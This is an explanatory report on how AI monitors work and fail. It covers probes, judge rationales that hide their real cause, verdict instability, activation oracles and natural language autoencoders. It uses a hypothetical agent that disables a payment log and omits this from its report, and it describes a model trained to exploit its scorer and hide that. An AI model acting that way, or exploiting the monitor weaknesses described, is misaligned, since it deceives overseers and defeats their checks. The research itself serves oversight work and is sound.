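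Better training data can prevent some of this. Wang and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different sources, so a classifier could easily learn differences in style. Tsatsos's probes, trained on XSTest's matched prompts, relied less on wording but still flagged many harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

Wang and colleagues found the fault by testing the probes as a whole on texts designed to separate phrasing from harm. A reviewer checking scores one at a time would probably have missed it, because most prompts in the original test had the right score.

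### Does a rationale give the real reason?

A text monitor can also have hidden biases that its rationale may not reveal. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues asked language models to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They added made-up labels, such as a date of 1950 for one text and 2025 for the other, then swapped the labels and asked again. A model that considers only the texts should make the same choice both times.

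Swapping the dates on two pieces of creative writing changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first by 71 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. GPT-4o's choices between answers to factual questions shifted by 30 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons on the factual questions, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. Labelling a text as human-written or AI-written had a smaller effect, and the judges almost never mentioned the labels.

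The judges in this study are now old, and a short reason leaves little room to mention every influence. How often a model mentions a cue is also an imperfect measure of its honesty. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model can repeat a hint only to reject it, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Still, someone who read the judges' reasons would usually not have learned that the dates mattered.

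A model's explanation can also change while its verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple had five small open models judge two paraphrases of the same summary, with misleading labels about who had written them. Even when a model reached the same verdict as it had without labels, its explanation was substantially different. For one model, Mistral-7B, about 43% of these explanations leaned towards the label, according to an automatic measure.

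Requiring evidence before the verdict reduced the effect of misleading labels. Tapwal and colleagues had the judges write notes with quotations, which they could not edit afterwards, and then score the summaries using only those notes. When the researchers replaced the misleading labels with the correct ones, judges with an ordinary prompt changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges with locked notes. The study reports no margins of error and covers only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the difference is large.

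Some safety monitors seem to decide before they write any reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained to screen for harmful content, by having them write their reasoning again. The verdict almost never changed. *RealGuard* (2026) deliberately separates the verdict from the explanation. Its guard reaches a verdict without writing anything, and a separately trained component produces an explanation if someone asks for one. The paper acknowledges that an explanation can be useful for review without causing the verdict, and that a fluent one can support a wrong decision.

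A written rationale can be good evidence about the transcript even if it is poor evidence about what caused the monitor to raise the alarm. If it cites line 212 as the place where the agent switched off the log, a reviewer can confirm that by reading the line. For a single alarm, checking the rationale against the transcript is also more practical than checking whether it explains the monitor's behavior. *ConsisGuard* (2026) proposes a similar standard for guard models, under which rationales should be based on the safety policy and verdicts should follow from the rationales. A reviewer can check both by reading.

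An unfaithful rationale is more dangerous when the monitor doesn't raise an alarm, because there may be no line in the transcript to cite. If mentioning a well-known company makes an alarm less likely, the monitor might still write only that the agent stayed within its instructions. Treating one rationale as a guide to the monitor's verdicts in other cases is also dangerous. To learn whether a company's name affects the verdict, an operator has to change the name and run the monitor again.

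### Would the monitor reach the same verdict again?

Operators often set a language model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next token instead of sampling. This reduces variation between runs but does not always remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one question it was still 50%.

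In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, without changing the model version. The flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. Flips were concentrated in close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average flip rate of about 5%, but about 40% on the items where it flipped at all.

These judges were comparing answers to general questions. *AURA-Eval* (2026) is closer to monitoring, because its judges assess how AI agents handle risk. Three judges each rated the same transcripts three times at temperature zero. Each judge's three runs usually agreed on whether the agent's action was safe, in 98.8% of cases for Claude Opus, 97.6% for Gemini and 94.0% for GPT-5.4. Newer models can be very stable. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude 4.6 Opus gave law essays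 almost identical grades each time, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied more.

A verdict can also stay the same across repeated runs but depend on how the policy is written. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model judged an agent that had republished copyrighted health information. It called the action safe in all three runs with the original policy, and again after the researchers rewrote the policy in the passive voice. With two other altered versions of the policy, it called the action unsafe and cited a copyright violation, although neither the transcript nor the correct answer had changed. Repeating the original prompt would not have exposed this problem.

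Instability matters less for a stored alarm, because the rationale and the two lines it cites can still be checked. It matters more if the shop appeals, because a second run might raise no alarm and leave the operator with two opposite verdicts from the same monitor. Running close cases several times and recording every verdict would at least make the disagreement visible.

Probes avoid most of this variation. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) calls its linear probe "deterministic by definition". That is true for a fixed activation, but the activation can change slightly if the operator runs the monitored model again. One cause Ayyagari suspects is rounding differences that depend on how a server groups requests. A score just above the threshold could then fall below it. If the probe reads only one activation, the operator can solve this problem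 by saving the original, which takes about 8 kilobytes for an activation of 4,096 two-byte numbers.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

A reviewer can check a rationale only by looking at the evidence, and people often don't. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied people working with a web-browsing agent that logs its actions. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

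Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and they were more confident when they missed an error. These results are tentative because each of the three studies had only 12 participants, but the task is similar to checking an alarm about an agent.

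*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. To help with the checking, each person saw either the full article, three relevant passages, or a language model's explanation.

| Help provided | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Average time |
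|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | About 74% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | About 81% | 33.0 seconds |
| Explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | About 40% | 25.4 seconds |

The shares of wrong answers caught can be calculated from the other averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with explanations were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so its explanations were one-sided. A monitor's rationale is similarly one-sided if its prompt asks only for reasons to support the verdict.

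In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed people different parts of an AI fact-checker's output and measured how well they judged 280 claims about which the AI was unsure. Seeing only the evidence (search results and quotations) raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not harm it where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than they did without help.

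Quoted evidence stopped helping as people gained experience. In a later round, unassisted participants were more accurate than before, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, now reduced accuracy. Professional reviewers of alarms might resemble these practised participants more than the beginners.

Explanations sometimes help people notice mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. When they saw only its answer, they rejected 27.5% of its wrong answers. With an explanation from a language model, they rejected 47.5% and accepted more of its correct answers. Showing the AI's probability, the closest equivalent to a probe score, did not raise overall accuracy, which was 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for the answer alone and 72.5% with the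 explanation. Explanations may have worked so well there because an LSAT question contains all the information needed to check an argument.

The way a monitor presents its rationale can reduce over-trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people were least likely to believe wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that visible inconsistencies in an explanation made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

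For a single alarm, the evidence therefore favours a text monitor that supplies quotations over one that argues well. In the shop's case, the reviewer should see lines 212 and 288 with the surrounding text before reading the verdict, along with the best innocent explanation the monitor can find, which might have pointed to line 240. A probe score gives the reviewer no quotations or explanations to check, but it also gives them no persuasive argument to believe. None of these experiments compared probe scores and written rationales on the same alarms, so it is unknown how many more errors reviewers would catch with a rationale.

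### Checking the monitor's overall record

An auditor can measure a monitor's error rates without an explanation of its decisions. If a probe flags 10 of the 1,000 harmless transcripts in a fixed test set, its false-alarm rate on that set is 1%, and anyone with the saved activations can reproduce this result. The rate on future traffic is less certain. Even if the transcripts are a random sample of that traffic, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

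A text monitor must be run several times to measure how much its error rates vary, although changes in individual verdicts may largely cancel out. Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same leading models in all ten runs, even though its verdicts on individual comparisons changed. When runs were compared, the top three or top five chosen by the less stable Claude Sonnet judges differed about half the time. An operator should therefore measure the variation in its own monitor.

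Probes are also easier to preserve. The weights and offset of a linear probe for activations of 4,096 numbers take about 16 kilobytes, so an operator can keep every version it has used, and an investigator can apply one to saved activations years later. A text monitor that runs on a rented model may no longer exist by then. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study.

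A text monitor's prompt is easier to read than a probe's weights, but it states what the operator asked for, which may not be what the monitor does. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) tried to summarise a harm-detecting judge's behaviour as a short list of rules. The rules matched the judge's decisions well, but people who read them understood the judge only slightly better than people who saw a simpler summary. Operators therefore still need to test a monitor, even if they have read its instructions or a summary of its behaviour.

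An operator can test either kind of monitor by changing a name, a date or the phrasing of a request and seeing whether the verdict changes, as Marioriyad and colleagues did with judges and Wang and colleagues did with probes. Testing a probe takes less computation, since one run per text is usually enough. But each edited text has to go through the monitored model again to test a probe, so an outside reviewer with only a transcript can test a text monitor this way but not a probe.

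## Can internal readings be turned into explanations people can check?

Researchers have tried to give reviewers more than a probe's score by showing the scores to a text monitor, which then writes a rationale, or by training a language model to describe the activations in words.

### Giving probe scores to a text monitor

In the online shop's case, the operator could score every token of the transcript for deception and add the scores to the text monitor's prompt. If the highest scores fall on line 288, where the agent claims to have changed only the script, the monitor can compare that claim with the rest of the transcript and find the command at line 212. The reviewer still gets a rationale that cites lines to look up, and the monitor is less likely to overlook the problem.

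To measure whether the scores help, researchers can run one text monitor on the same transcripts with and without them and compare its performance. In 2025, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim used this difference, or boost, to compare deception probes in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. If a monitor's AUROC is 0.90 from the text alone and 0.93 with the scores, the boost is 0.03. An accurate probe can have a boost of zero if the monitor already catches the same cases. Parrack and colleagues described the boosts from existing probes as "weak but encouraging".

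The research group EleutherAI got a similarly modest gain from adding internal signals to a text-only detector in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. The text-only detector, which used a 9-billion-parameter model as the judge, had an average AUROC of 0.926 across three model families and two datasets. Adding the monitored models' internal signals raised the average to 0.945, but lowered the result in one of the six combinations of model family and dataset. EleutherAI combined the scores after the judge had finished, so the result doesn't show whether a judge can make good use of internal signals.

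Most of that gain probably didn't come from probes. For every transcript, the detector prompted the monitored model to say whether its own reply had been honest and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It used a linear probe only when the transcript involved tools and contained no factual claims to check. EleutherAI's caution was justified because each of the five linear probes it tested gave honest replies higher deception scores than dishonest ones on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Using such scores to guide a text monitor would direct it to the wrong replies.

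A probe built to assist a text monitor might do better. In one proposal, a first probe that uses little compute checks all traffic, and a second probe scores individual sentences in the conversations the first one flags. A language-model auditor then reads those conversations along with the sentence scores. The operator would judge the first probe by how many harmful cases it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, and the second by how much it improves the auditor's verdicts.

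The auditor could easily count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, where one run in 1,000 was deceptive, the first probe was 80 times as likely to flag a deceptive run as an honest one, so about 7% of its alarms were correct. If the auditor then sees a high score from another probe that makes the same mistakes, and treats it as new evidence of the same strength, it will raise its estimate of the chance of deception from 7% to about 86%. The operator could train the auditor to allow for this overlap, or show it only which sentences score above or below the transcript's average.

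A monitor given a high score may write a plausible reason to justify it. The operator can test for this by running the monitor again without the scores, or with the scores moved to other sentences. If the verdict changes, it was not based on the text alone, and the reviewer should know that. When the only evidence of deception is in the activations, the monitor cannot cite a line of the text and can only report that the score was high.

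### How an activation oracle answers questions

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the monitored model. A reviewer would use one as follows:

1. Run the monitored model on a text and record its activations at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this statement true?"
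3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation to the vector at its placeholder.
4. Let the oracle finish processing the prompt and write its answer.

If h is the oracle's own vector at a placeholder and v is the recorded activation, step 3 replaces h with

h + |h| · v/|v|

where |h| is the length of h. This scales the recorded activation to the length of the oracle's own vector, so that neither overwhelms the other. For example, if h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9).

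Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In the largest group of examples, the oracle predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations. In the others, it answered questions about the monitored model's system prompt or yes-or-no questions about a text. Training took 10 hours on one H100 processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the equivalent of 90 hours on one newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

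The first results were promising. One test used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, as in the game Taboo. Although the oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracle training needs questions with known answers, which researchers don't have for a model's hidden beliefs. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which produced the 16% test-awareness figure discussed earlier, don't need them. An NLA has two parts. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the monitored model and train them in four steps:

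1. Cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 list what a model would need to consider to continue each text.
2. Train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
3. Have the verbalizer write several explanations of each new activation, and have the reconstructor turn each explanation back into an activation.
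4. Reward the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions, and train the reconstructor to reduce its remaining error. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 with new activations.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean activation every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. For example, if the average squared error is 0.15 and the average squared distance from the mean is 0.50, the FVE is 0.70. The summaries in step 2 typically give an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

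The finished verbalizer produces a few short passages for each activation without a reviewer having to ask a question, so it can suggest causes that nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's passages mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the user's message mentioned vodka. Researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

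Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model it had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. According to Anthropic, AI agents with an NLA but no access to the model's training data identified this hidden motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

### Does a good reconstruction mean a true explanation?

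An explanation can score highly without being true, because training rewards only the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training compares each reconstruction only with its target activation. An explanation therefore doesn't have to rule out other accounts. In the shop's case, "the agent is writing its final report to a customer" might recover most of the activation whether or not the report is honest.

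The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code in which ordinary words carry information no reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

However, the explanations contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. One described a quotation about a white jacket, but the text contained no such quotation. Further training did not make these errors less common. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for recurring themes and try to confirm important findings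 by other methods.

A better reconstruction score doesn't always mean a more useful explanation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested them along the way. Results on all their tests improved in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model was solving a mathematics problem. A developer that checked only the reconstruction score would have missed this decline.

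### Tests of activation oracles

Oracles have had more serious problems. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested public oracles for Qwen3 models on safety-related tasks. In 77 tests on reasoning about varied problems, 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". Other answers were specific but wrong. When the model was working out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

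Correct answers were also hard to interpret. Oracles are trained largely to predict nearby words, so they can often recover the text around an activation and paraphrase it. A text monitor could paraphrase the same text without any activations. Jakkli and colleagues call the oracles' approach text inversion, and they designed three tasks on which it would not help.

| What the oracle had to work out | Why nearby text couldn't help | Result |
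|---|---|---|
| Which number the model was about to give | The activations came from before the answer, and the model wrote no reasoning | The same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem |
| Whether the user's opinion had influenced the answer | The model's reasoning never mentioned the user's opinion | AUROC of 0.60 at best |
| Whether a puzzle lacked necessary information | The oracle received activations for the same words in both cases | Same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases |

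For the third task, Jakkli and colleagues took neutral phrases from the model's work on complete puzzles and inserted them into its work on versions with a fact missing. The oracle reported missing information for 59% of the phrases when the puzzle was complete and 57% when it was incomplete. It almost never identified the missing fact.

Oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, but probably not by reading the model's internal state. Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to reconsider, but left the words at the tested position unchanged. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, each time repeating a keyword that appeared just before the tested position.

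An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues used one to check whether Qwen was hiding information about politically sensitive topics in China. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts. On two of the three topics, it detected censorship more often without activations than with them. The test had only three questions per topic, but it shows that a correct answer doesn't prove the oracle used the activations.

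Oracles succeeded at some tasks closer to their training. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to a model's activations, the oracle mentioned the sea and adventure even though the model's text had hardly changed. The oracle also picked the right one of four possible reasons for reconsidering 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at the tested position, but the test had only 15 questions.

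The version for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that all future evaluations include a run without activations and tasks where paraphrase can't help. It treats the results as a setback for the released oracles but considers the problems fixable.

### Can better training fix the oracles?

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) answered some of these criticisms in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The team included Karvonen, who led the original work on oracles, and Nanda, who supervised the critical tests. They argue that the poor result on sycophancy was largely due to poor calibration, because Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, but the difference between its internal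 scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.83.

This only partly answers the criticism. Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUROC, and if they calculated it from such scores, a constant preference for "No" would not have lowered it. The result also favours using the oracle as a classifier. A reviewer who relies on the difference between "Yes" and "No" again has a number that needs a threshold, without an explanation for it.

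Bauer and colleagues then changed the oracle's training, and the largest improvement came from new questions. A language model split the monitored model's reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer it from the activations of the first part. The researchers also used activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, trained the oracle on text the monitored model had written, and strengthened the added activations.

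Together these changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where 0 is chance. The new oracle gave more specific answers, but Bauer and colleagues say it still hallucinates frequently. Oracles they trained for particular classification tasks did no better than simple linear probes. The researchers also acknowledge that in many settings a person could learn the same thing by reading the model's chain of thought, and they expect oracles to be most useful when a model does much of its reasoning without writing it down.

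*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle's answer normally contains no sign of how certain it is. One remedy is to ask the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were correct 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, the agreed answer was correct 94.3% of the time. But only 19.4% of cases passed this filter, so a reviewer would have no usable answer for the rest.

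### Oracles that miss what they were trained on

Agreement between samples doesn't help if an oracle consistently fails to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations and another on the original model's. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was worse at finding "leaf", although one might expect that training to make it especially good at this.

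On the models with the most specialised training, the original model's oracle named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. The "leaf" oracle could find "moon" even in a model that was hiding both words. On models trained to refuse direct questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

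A linear probe could detect the missing word in the oracle's own activations, although the oracle didn't write it. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the word became more likely to appear in the answer. A possible explanation is that the secret was present throughout training and so never helped the oracle decide between answers.

All five words come from one artificial task and one base model, so it is unclear how common such blind spots are. Blind spots would be dangerous in an audit because the oracle might miss the trait that affects everything the suspect model does. NLAs may be less vulnerable. Anthropic trained the NLA in its auditing game from the suspect model itself, and the NLA still sometimes revealed the hidden motive.

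### Is an explanation easier to audit than a score?

A reviewer can compare an explanation's claims with the transcript, but can't do this with a score of 0.91. Suppose a verbalizer reads the activation at line 288 in the shop's case and writes "the agent is leaving out that it switched off the payment log to avoid complaints". The reviewer can confirm that the agent switched off the log and didn't mention it. The transcript may not show whether it did so to avoid complaints, which is the part that needed activations. Explanations are therefore easiest to check when a text monitor could have provided the same information.

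Claims about hidden states need indirect tests. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports one in which three copies of a model, each with a different secret word, read identical text. The same verbalizer gave a different answer for each copy, so it must have used the activations rather than only paraphrasing the text. Such a test can show that a verbalizer is able to read some hidden information, but not that a particular statement about a different model's motives is true.

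Reviewers often want to know what caused a model to act as it did, and there has been little progress in using NLAs to find out. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a mark next to each right answer, then one with the mark next to a wrong answer. When Qwen chose the wrong answer, they checked whether it would have done so without the mark. They then had a language model predict the result of that check from the NLA's explanation. Its accuracy did not improve after the first 100 training steps or with any of their changes to the NLA.

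They suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite another study in which several activation tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. A reviewer can test whether a sentence mattered by removing it and running the model again, which requires no interpretation.

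Some of the NLAs' other successes may also matter less when a stronger text monitor is available. Qwen3-8B was better at judging an essay writer's native language or a book's period from NLA explanations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone.

Late in training, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones, which substantially reduced false claims in the explanations. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. This reward covers only claims that someone can check against the text, so it doesn't directly make claims about hidden beliefs more accurate.

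An oracle or verbalizer is therefore a second model, and an operator must measure its errors as well as those of the monitored model. Unlike a linear probe, a verbalizer has billions of parameters and can give a different explanation of the same activation each time. Its explanations are more useful for suggesting what to investigate, as with the Russian replies, than as evidence for suspending a customer.

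### Translators need access and upkeep too

Cost also limits how much of a transcript a reviewer can have explained. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. If the agent's 300-line transcript contains 6,000 tokens, explaining all of them would take 3 million tokens, or $30 at the imaginary price of $10 per million used earlier. Explaining only the 50 tokens with the highest probe scores would cost 25 cents. Averaging the activations over a passage and explaining the result also saves money, and it helped Bazzani and Mossing detect invented facts that ran through a whole passage. Averaging worked less well for detecting secret words, which were clearest at a few tokens.

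Both kinds of translator require activations, and building one usually also requires a copy of the monitored model to fine-tune. An outside evaluator that receives activations but not weights would therefore have to rely on the developer's translator and test both the translator and the activations. For open models, Anthropic has released trained NLAs and the code to train more.

A text monitor that receives probe scores also depends on access to activations. After every update, the operator has to check both the probe and whether the monitor still interprets the probe's scores correctly.

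Translators can keep working after small model updates. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs, without retraining them, on lightly fine-tuned models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. But reconstruction is a lenient test. When *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged verbalizers to twelve models with secret words, they named the word at only 14% to 27% of token positions. The paper notes that training a new verbalizer for each fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit.

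A new base model usually needs a new translator, unless adapters like those of Kim and colleagues can connect the model to an old translator. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, far more computation than refitting a linear probe takes. Retraining an oracle after each update could also make it worse. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the oracle trained before the update found the secret far more often than the one trained after it. A developer would therefore need to keep the old oracle and test it alongside the retrained one on every new checkpoint.
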